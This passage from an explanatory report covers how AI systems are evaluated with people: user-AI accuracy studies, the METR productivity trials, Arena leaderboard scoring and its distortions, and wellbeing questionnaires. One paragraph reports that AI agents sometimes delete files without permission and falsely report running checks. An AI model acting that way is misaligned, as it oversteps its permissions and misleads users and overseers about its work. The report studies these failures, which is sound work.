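Medicine could be a special case, because most people do not know which symptoms matter. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) made a similar comparison with MMLU, one of the most widely used multiple-choice benchmarks. They selected 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral judgment, after checking them for errors, and recruited 650 online workers for the main study. Each worker answered some questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Some went straight to the chatbot, while others first tried each question themselves. Workers earned ten cents for each correct answer. They could not copy and paste the question, so they had to type their own messages.

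Chang and colleagues measured AI-alone accuracy in more than one way. When GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, and had five example questions in the prompt, it got 49% of the high-school mathematics questions right. When it could write out an answer freely, it got 85%. Across all subjects and both models, the single-letter scores differed from user-AI accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, and the free-text scores by 10. The table uses the free-text scores and the results from workers who went straight to the chatbot. "People alone" gives the range across the groups assigned to the two models.

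| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78–81% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High-school maths | 41–45% | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 28–40% | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Physics | 46–55% | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73–79% | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

In mathematics and physics, people using GPT-4o scored much higher than people working alone, but 7 to 21 points lower than GPT-4o alone. People using Llama roughly matched Llama alone in those subjects. On the moral questions, they did far better than Llama but no better than people without a chatbot. As a result, the average gap between the two models shrank from 25 points when the models were tested alone to 9 when people used them, and to 5 among workers who had tried each question first. Someone choosing between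 a cheap model and an expensive one could reasonably decide differently after seeing the results for people using them.

*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) reports a similar pattern for assistants that look up documents before answering. People working with an assistant were more accurate than the model alone, and the accuracy gap between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models closed. Participants still rated the larger model as more reliable.

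Only 34% of the ChatBench conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the person restates the question almost exactly, the model answers and the person submits that answer. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong that the model always got right alone. In 36% of these, the model gave the right answer but the person submitted a different one. In the rest, the model answered wrongly or gave no clear answer, often because the person had asked a related question and left out something essential. People lost less accuracy after the model's reply than in the Oxford experiment, perhaps because a worker choosing from four options can recognise the right one more easily than a patient filling in a blank form.

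The ban on pasting probably widened the gap. Chang and colleagues defend it by arguing that a person with a real question usually has it in mind and has no text to copy. That is true of someone asking about a sore calf, but much less true of a student asking about homework.

The chatbots clearly helped people in ChatBench, unlike in the Oxford study. Workers who answered first alone and then with a chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The comparator (what the control group does instead) probably explains much of the difference between the studies. ChatBench's workers had no outside help when they answered alone, whereas Oxford's control group could use the internet, as people without a chatbot would in practice.

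ChatBench also trained GPT-4o to simulate users more realistically, using real conversations about 237 of the questions, and tested it on the other 159. Before this training, the simulated users made too few mistakes, as Oxford's had. Their accuracy on each question correlated with that of real people at 0.41 when the assistant was GPT-4o and 0.39 when it was Llama. Training raised the correlations to 0.63 and 0.65, but for Llama the free-text score, which needs no simulated user, already reached 0.61. The trained simulator also learned from people answering the same kinds of questions in the same study, so a new task might need new human data first.

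### Medical students who entered the whole case

Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, got a very different result with GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford study. Between January and March 2025, they randomly assigned 68 students at Marburg University to diagnose three written cases using either conventional resources (mostly Google and a medical reference site) or those resources plus GPT-4o. The students with GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% in the control group. They also did slightly better than GPT-4o's first suggestions, which were right 71.6% of the time.

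Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the people, the task or the procedure. The procedure removed the first loss almost completely. Roemer and colleagues gave students a standard prompt and told them to enter the complete case, and staff made them start again if they left anything out. The prompt asked for five diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a short explanation, so the students did not have to find the advice in a long reply. They also had the training to judge the advice, and they had already worked through each case once without the model. The trial therefore shows what people can do with a model's answer when the model has all the facts. Roemer and colleagues say that the standard prompt may have made performance look better than it would be in practice.

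The result also depends heavily on which three cases the researchers picked. Each group of 34 students gave 102 answers, and the GPT-4o group got 46 more right than the control group. One case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels that no student in the control group put first, accounts for 29 of those 46. The GPT-4o group's lead over the model alone was six answers.

In another case, about a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, the share of students with the right diagnosis fell from 73.5% before using GPT-4o to 52.9% afterwards. The model put the right diagnosis first for only 17.6% of students, and it usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a childhood disease. Two students kept their correct diagnosis after asking the chatbot about the age limit for the juvenile disease. Almost all of the model's wrong first suggestions in the trial came from this case, so the trial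 provides little evidence of how well students resist bad advice in general.

### Knowing when to accept the answer

Average accuracy can hide the losses from bad AI advice behind the gains from good advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) separates the two by reanalysing an earlier experiment on three decision tasks. In all three, people with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. But on each of the 23 items that the AI got wrong, people with AI help did worse than people without it.

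The paper compares these results with an ideal team that takes the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise answers as an unaided person would:

$$\text{ideal accuracy} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[a_j + (1-a_j)\,p_j\right]$$

Here $J$ is the number of items, $a_j$ is 1 if the AI gets item $j$ right and 0 otherwise, and $p_j$ is the share of unaided people who get it right. On one task, people alone scored 87.7%, the AI alone 84.0% and the two together 91.2%. The ideal team would have scored 96.9%, so the real teams gained 3.5 of the 9.2 points available above the better solo score, or 38%. On the other tasks they gained 36% and 21%. No real team could reach the ideal, because it would have to know in advance when the AI was wrong, but the formula shows how much teams could gain from a better sense of when to trust the AI.

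Physicians also have difficulty telling a model's correct advice from its incorrect advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. They adopted the model's answer in 64.3% of cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where they had been right and it was wrong. When they judged that at least one cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice more often (77%, up from 34%) but resisted incorrect advice less often (35%, down from 92%). Some may have judged a source supportive because they already believed the answer.

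Trials with physicians also show that people may not perform well with a model that performs well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of these trials. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, AI help improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

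Answering questions about a task is also easier than doing it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on difficult biology questions from about 5% to over 17%, and often made them as accurate as the models themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where participants who used the models more did no better. Both trial groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show how to handle equipment. The paper suggests that benchmarks written by experts may overestimate how useful a model is to untrained people, but adds that more practice with the models might have helped.

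### Practice grades and exam grades

User-AI accuracy matters most if the person will always have the system and only needs the answer. A pupil doing practice problems, however, needs to be able to solve the next one without help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in *PNAS* in 2025, measured pupils' accuracy with the AI and without it, among nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

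A control group of pupils practised with textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a version of GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with prompts designed to protect learning. During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than in the control group and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam that followed, which pupils took without chatbots, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group.

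Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed the harm, but although its users' practice grades had more than doubled, they ended up only roughly level with classmates who had used just books and notes. A company that tracked practice grades would have ranked the two tutors correctly but counted both as large improvements on having no tutor.

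That experiment took place in one school with a 2023 model, and students used the chatbots for only a few sessions. A newer experiment suggests the problem can last longer. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a three-month study of chess clubs by Hamsa Bastani and co-authors, in which students who could use an AI tutor whenever they liked improved less than half as much as a comparison group. Students over-relied on the tutor even though they understood that it slowed their progress, so warning them may not be enough.

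### Feeling faster and being faster

The students in the Marburg trial became more accurate after using GPT-4o, and their average confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10. Before they used it, the more confident students were more often right, but afterwards confidence no longer predicted whether an answer was correct. People may also misjudge how much time a system saves them, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found with software developers.

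Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to complete, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, task by task, whether a developer could use AI tools. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect is the percentage change in time:

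$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

The developers forecast that AI would cut the time by 24% ($S$ = −24%). After the study, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. The measured $S$ was +19%, with an interval from +2% to +39%. At that rate, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes with it, while the developers would believe it had taken about 80. Outside experts had forecast even larger savings, 39% for those in economics and 38% for those in machine learning.

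The developers themselves reported how long each task took, so the finding does not depend on outside timing that they might dispute. Their reports on single tasks were accurate enough for random assignment to reveal a slowdown, but they still misjudged the overall effect, understandably, because no developer did the same task both with and without AI. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings. The developers in the study were experts working on large codebases they knew well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before.

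Even in this trial, developers could influence the result by choosing which tasks to submit. One of them wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended work where AI might have helped more.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in completion time with AI was −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both estimates now suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero.

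METR regards these data as only weak evidence and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were keeping back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how much time they had spent on each task. METR is therefore changing its method. It is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, though it notes that this last option would make recruitment even harder.

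The follow-up shows that the slowdown no longer describes current tools, but it does not make developers' impressions more reliable. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speedup of three times. The same people estimated a much smaller gain in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed and value can differ because people may use AI to quickly do things they would not otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

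## How preference ratings become scores, and what distorts them

People can say whether they like a chatbot's answer even when they misjudge how much time the chatbot saves them. But thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes, rating scales and choices between two answers each lose some information, and combining thousands of these judgments into one score requires assumptions that can be wrong.

### Thumbs, scales and votes

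Users can give a thumbs up or thumbs down with one tap, so a company can collect these ratings during ordinary use. The rating doesn't record what the user was comparing the answer with. The woman with the swollen calf, for example, gave the friendly reply a thumbs up without seeing the blunt one. Ratings also come only from users who bother to tap. If one model gets 90% thumbs up and another gets 85%, the first may just have had easier questions or more cheerful users.

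A rating scale gives more detail and lets an evaluator ask about separate qualities, but people use the numbers differently. Suppose a strict rater would give answer A a 4 and answer B a 3, while a generous rater would give them 7 and 6. Both prefer A by one point, but if the strict rater sees only A and the generous rater sees only B, B gets the higher score, 6 to 4.

Asking each person to choose between two answers avoids this problem, but the choice doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was, or whether either was any good. A choice between two dangerous answers is recorded the same way as a choice between two excellent ones.

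A single vote also combines qualities people can judge easily with qualities they can hardly judge. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the HUMAINE study, in which people talked to two unnamed models at once and then compared them on several qualities. Participants declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. An everyday conversation apparently gives people little reason to think one model is safer than another, so their overall votes probably contain little information about safety.

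### From votes to points

A leaderboard could list the share of votes that each model wins, but this would flatter a model that had mostly met weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, corrects for the strength of the opposition. It gives each model a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one model beats the other. On the 400-point scale familiar from chess ratings, the formula is

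$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(B-A)/400}}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two models' scores. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes. A 200-point lead means winning 76%, and a 400-point lead 91%.

In early September 2026, the top two models on Arena, the best-known leaderboard of this kind, were 2 points apart. By the same formula, the leader should win 50.3% of votes against the runner-up. If only direct contests between the two counted, it would take roughly 116,000 votes to show that a 2-point lead was not luck, compared with about 50 votes for a 100-point lead.

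Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the votes people cast most probable. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 500 points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. Arena therefore fixes the scale by giving an old language model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports that Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss for each model, and a decided vote as two wins for the winner.

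The formula can compare models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula puts A 200 points ahead of C and predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. But voters may still prefer C to A, perhaps because they like its style better, and then no single list of scores can describe all three comparisons correctly.

### The same formula inside a reward model

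A leaderboard uses Bradley–Terry to estimate one number for each chatbot, whereas a reward model reads a question $x$ and an answer $y$ and produces a number $r(x,y)$ for that particular answer. Suppose a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. The reward model's predicted probability of that choice is

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

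This is the leaderboard formula in different units, with one unit of reward worth about 174 points. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the raters' choices:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. Minimising this loss is the same as making the observed choices as probable as possible.

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the friendly reply about the calf a score of 1.2 and the blunt reply 0.2. It then predicts a 73% probability that a rater will prefer the friendly one. If the rater does prefer it, the loss is 0.31 and training changes little. If the rater prefers the blunt reply, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order. The rater's choice is the only information in the loss about which answer is better, so if raters consistently miss some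 kind of mistake, the loss doesn't teach the reward model to score it lower.

### Arena in 2026

Arena began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena and was later known as LMArena. A visitor types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names after the visitor votes and then draws a new pair. Visitors can also compare models they choose by name, but those votes don't affect the ranking. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. Most conversations therefore produce no vote, partly because one mode of the site doesn't prompt visitors to vote.

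Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a public model joins the leaderboard once its score has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes. New and leading models can be shown to voters more often than others, so the calculation reweights the votes to compensate. Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has also offered scores from reward models trained on millions of preferences from its users. A new model can therefore have a score before many people have voted on it, but that score is a prediction based on past votes, so it will repeat any bias in them.

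Voters may favour an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. To correct for this, Arena adds style features to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimates how much each contributes to winning. If answers twice as long as their rivals won as often as a 30-point lead would predict, the correction would take 30 points off a model that always wrote twice as much as its opponents. But a longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, and the votes alone can't separate that from a preference for length.

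In July 2026 Arena added an optional correction for factual errors. AI search agents check the individual claims in a sample of the answers, and the model with the more accurate answer wins that comparison. By default, these results make up 25% of the adjusted score and votes make up the rest. The correction never penalises a model for making no checkable claims, though such a model will probably lose votes. Arena considers style a legitimate part of communicating well but worries that good style can hide mistakes, so the correction looks for mistakes directly.

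Arena had by then checked more than 2 million claims. Answers in its main text section contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims there were true. If errors occurred at random, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim, but fewer would if errors clustered in a few answers. Across models, votes and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level, while OpenAI's GPT models rose or stayed level.

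Arena now also sells evaluations to businesses and to the developers whose models it ranks. In June 2026 it reported annualised revenue of $100 million, and in October it announced a $200 million investment that valued it at $3.1 billion. Earning money from the companies it ranks gives Arena a conflict of interest, but it publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work.

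On the same day in October, Arena introduced the Arena Alignment Index, which doesn't depend on votes about which answer is better. The index covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as file editors, and compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions with real users. It tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive reports that a task is complete. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. According to Arena, even the leading models sometimes delete files without permission or report checks that they never ran. Votes are a poor way to catch these false reports, since a user who believes one will probably like the result.

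### Publishing the best of many tries

Developers usually have several candidate versions of a model shortly before release. Arena lets them test these versions under code names, and those that are never released get no public score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tracked the code-named models on the site from January to March 2025. They traced 27 to Meta, in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google, and found none from academic labs.

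Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good, because one of them will have been lucky with its voters. If the scores are normally distributed around a common average with a standard deviation of $s$ points, the best of ten will exceed the average by about $1.5s$, the best of 20 by $1.9s$ and the best of 50 by $2.2s$. The amount of inflation therefore depends mostly on $s$.

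Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures from their simulation. In their summary of the findings, they put the gain from ten versions at about 100 points, which implies that $s$ is about 65 points. In their description of the simulation, they put the gain from 20 versions at about 50 points, which implies that $s$ is about 27 points.

Arena replied that the spread was arbitrary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, and said it would disappear as new users voted on the released model. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

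However, a developer's versions differ. Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at Cohere, submitted two versions of the company's Aya-Vision-32B model to Arena. Both had done well in Cohere's internal tests. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may be luck, but any real difference would persist with new votes. Arena sees no harm in testing several versions, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that the version that wins the most votes on Arena is not necessarily better elsewhere, and that a developer with only one entry cannot choose among versions.

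The two sides also disagreed about a test of two identical copies of the smaller Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so a gap this size is expected from chance. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can choose to publish only the higher score benefits from chance.

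The 100-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much private testing inflates scores in practice. Nobody outside Arena can estimate this well without the scores of the versions that developers withdrew. But first and second place are 2 points apart, so an 11-point advantage would be enough to decide which model ranks first.

Arena denied having favoured large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Its 2026 rules still allow multiple versions, and developers still get the results for unreleased ones privately. But a model tested privately now has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive after its release. The new votes correct for a score that was high by luck, but developers can still choose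 the version that voters like best. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time.

Llama 4 shows why it matters which version of a model a developer submits. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement reproduced in Willison (2025). Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly downloadable version to the site for separate testing. Under the current rules, a developer that wants an early score on the leaderboard must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

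Developers whose models appear more often also collect more of the questions that Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. To test the effect of this data, they trained versions of a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from 0 to 70% increased the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an LLM judge, so the result may not hold for human voters. Singh and colleagues chose the test because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. The experiment shows that a developer can train for this style of question without improving the model much in general, but it doesn't measure how many points that would add on the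 live site.

Retiring models also distorts scores. Bradley–Terry uses shared opponents to compare models that never faced each other, so it needs enough of those opponents. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, while Arena's official list of retired models contained 47. If users' questions also change over time, a retired model's score is based on an easier or harder mix than a current model's. Arena now keeps a public list of all the models it has retired.

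### How few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete from Arena's data to change which model comes first. Testing every combination of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote influenced the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones and recalculated all the scores. The recalculation confirms the ranking changes they report, but the method may miss others.

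Huang and colleagues found that deleting 0.003% of the votes was enough to put a different model on top. That would be one or two votes in a set of 50,000, about the size of one they analysed. The deleted votes were chosen to have the greatest effect on the ranking, and deleting the same number at random would hardly ever matter. The ranking was fragile where the scores were close, so the finding mostly restates that the leaders are tied. It does not mean that the top model might really belong in tenth place.

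A model's lead can also be smaller than the uncertainty in its score. An example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a guide to its public ranking code, puts OpenAI's o3 at 1,079.4 and a 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o at 1,078.1. Each score has a confidence interval of about plus or minus 7 points, so the order of the two is uncertain. Arena publishes these intervals and marks the ties they imply, but announcements that a model has "taken first place" usually omit them.

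People can also distort the ranking on purpose, and Huang and colleagues cite research showing that a few hundred false votes can change the top places.

The rankings were noticeably more stable on MT-bench, a smaller comparison of chatbots. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because MT-bench uses expert raters and carefully written questions. Replacing people with LLM judges did not make rankings systematically more or less stable, but it does introduce another bias. Arena found in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than human voters prefer those answers.

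### Whose preferences count

Arena's voters are whoever visits the site and chooses to vote. For HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, instead paid 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. They recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and weighted the results to match the census. Participants chose their own topics but had to exchange at least three messages with the two models they were comparing, and both models received the same text.

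Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models by this measure. The rest of the ranking varied most with raters' age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among British people, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

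Some of this movement in the rankings must be noise. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so an average model took part in only about 130 to 190 per group, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But the age groups were about as large as the political and ethnic ones, so noise doesn't explain why the rankings shifted nearly twice as much with age. Someone choosing a chatbot for a retirement home would have good reason to look at older people's ratings, because rankings from a site with mostly young visitors could lead them to the wrong model.

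Even with a perfectly representative sample, a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. If 70 out of 100 people slightly prefer a chatbot that reassures them, while the other 30 badly need one that is blunt, the reassuring chatbot will lead by 147 points. Its lead would be the same if the 70 cared deeply and the 30 hardly at all.

Raters' expertise also matters, because they can mark down only the mistakes they notice. Petrova and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people's feedback underrepresents factual errors and favours answers that sound assertive. They also cite evidence that people give more weight than advanced models do to whether an answer agrees with them. The obvious remedy in medicine is to ask physicians, but it is less clear who the experts are for everyday advice.

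In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited people who give advice at work, such as teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and human resources staff. They call these raters experts but acknowledge that the word may not strictly apply. The first of their two studies used 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, raters saw four unlabelled replies: the comment with the most votes, another highly rated comment, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They rated each reply on a seven-point scale for qualities such as clarity, warmth and likely effectiveness, then ranked all four, once for overall effectiveness and once for likely long-term benefit.

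The raters ranked both models above the most popular human comment, and the gap was wider for long-term benefit. They often recognised the AI replies as AI but still preferred them. GPT-4o, the older model, beat GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model at the time, so a model with higher benchmark scores can still give advice that people rate lower.

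This is good evidence that AI advice can compete with the best that a large forum produces, at least on a single reply to a non-urgent problem. It is weaker evidence that experts and ordinary users disagree, because Reddit's users never voted on the AI replies and might have liked them just as much. The people who wrote the posts were not asked whether the advice suited them, and the ranking for long-term benefit was a prediction about what would help.

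In the second study, the top-ranked reply depended on the question raters were asked. Kumar and colleagues had a language model revise both human comments and GPT-4o's replies, then asked raters to rank the results. Revised human comments came first for best overall reply, but revised GPT-4o replies came first for long-term benefit. A company that asks raters "Which answer do you prefer?" may therefore choose a different system from one that asks which answer will help more in the long run, even if the same people answer both questions.

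### Where ratings and benchmarks agree

Despite these problems, ratings avoid some faults of answer keys. Arena's users bring new questions every day, so a developer can't simply train a model on the answers. Bradley–Terry scores have no maximum, so a better model can always score higher than the last one. Singh and colleagues criticize the site but credit it with covering open-ended uses that multiple-choice tests had missed.

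Models that score higher on benchmarks also often get higher ratings from people. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared people's evaluations of four of Meta's Llama 2 chat models from 2023 with the models' scores on 160 standard benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the human evaluations. If that held in general, developers could use cheap automatic tests to predict much of how people would rate a model, and it would also suggest that people reward real ability and not just charm.

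Models with higher benchmark scores got worse results on some of the human ratings for safety and honesty, a pattern that a single combined rating would have hidden.

With only four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. These four also came from one family and differed mainly in size, and if larger models in a family are better at nearly everything, they will rank in the same order on nearly every measure. Arena's factuality results come from many more models, most of them much newer, and show only a weak correlation between votes and accuracy. The two findings are compatible, because votes and accuracy scores can both place a large model above a small one from the same family but still rank today's leading models differently.

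## How a change in a user's wellbeing is measured

Finding out whether a chatbot left people better off takes longer than collecting their votes for an answer, which they can cast within seconds of reading it. For wellbeing, it nearly always depends on questionnaires.

### What the questionnaires ask

Wellbeing covers several things that can change independently. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, separates affect (how a person feels at a given moment), life evaluation (a considered judgment of one's life or part of it) and eudaimonia (the sense that what one does is worthwhile, and that one is competent and autonomous). Clinical symptoms are distinct from all three. Almost everyone feels sad or worried at times, so a screening questionnaire for depression is meant to identify people who have felt that way often over a period of weeks.

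For example, an hour with a chatbot might improve the mood of a woman whose friend has stopped answering her messages, but leave her just as dissatisfied with her social life and, if she was already depressed, just as depressed.

| Questionnaire | What people rate | Period | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANAS (mood) | 20 words such as "inspired" and "upset" | Varies, from "right now" to "in general" | 10–50 for positive feelings, 10–50 for negative ones |
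| Life satisfaction | One question | Life at present | 0–10 |
| WHO-5 (general wellbeing) | Five statements such as "I have felt calm and relaxed" | Past two weeks | 0–100, poor below 50 |
| PHQ-2 (depression) | Low mood and loss of interest | Past two weeks | 0–6, cut-off 3 |
| GAD-2 (anxiety) | Nervousness and uncontrollable worry | Past two weeks | 0–6, cut-off 3 |
| UCLA loneliness scale, short form | Lacking companionship, feeling left out, feeling isolated | None stated | 3–9, higher is lonelier |

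On the PANAS (Positive and Negative Affect Schedule), people rate how strongly they feel various positive and negative emotions from 1 to 5. Positive and negative emotions have separate scores because a person can feel both strongly on the same day. The OECD recommends asking how people felt over the past 24 hours or less, since they remember longer periods less accurately.

People taking the World Health Organization's WHO-5 answer each statement from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"), and the researcher adds up the answers and multiplies the total by four. Someone who answers 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 gets 13 × 4 = 52. Lowering one of those answers by a step would make the score 48. WHO (2024) treats a score below 50 as a reason to check for a condition such as depression. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, gives 10 points as the smallest clinically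 relevant change.

The PHQ-2 and GAD-2 each have two questions, which people answer from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). *Which Protective Factors Are Associated with the Mental Health of Syrian Students* lists the PHQ-2 problems as feeling "down, depressed or hopeless" and having "little interest or pleasure in doing things". A person who has just one of these problems nearly every day scores 3, which is the cut-off.

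Someone can reach the PHQ-2 cut-off without having major depression. Levis, Sun and He (2020), in *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 alone and in combination with the PHQ-9*, pooled data on 44,318 people whose PHQ-2 scores could be compared with a diagnostic interview. In the studies with the most flexible kind of interview, a cut-off of 3 correctly identified 72% of people with major depression and 85% of people without it. At those rates, screening 1,000 people of whom 100 are depressed would flag 72 depressed people and 135 others, so only about a third of those flagged would have the condition. A cut-off of 2 would flag 91 of the 100, but also 297 people who are not depressed.

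A questionnaire's accuracy also depends on who answers it. The study of Syrian students cites figures of 86% and 83% for the GAD-2 at a cut-off of 3, while *Improving weight loss among young adults with excess body weight* cites 71% and 69% for adults in Australia.

For the short loneliness scale, people report how often they have each of three feelings: hardly ever (1), some of the time (2) or often (3). The scale doesn't measure how many people someone sees, so a user who spends every evening with an AI companion could score as less lonely without having met anyone. Researchers who care about both loneliness and social contact need to ask about contact separately.

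### From points to an effect size

Three points is half the range of the PHQ-2, but on the WHO-5 it is less than one step on one question. To compare results across questionnaires, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which describes how much people's scores typically vary. The result is a standardised effect size, usually Cohen's $d$:

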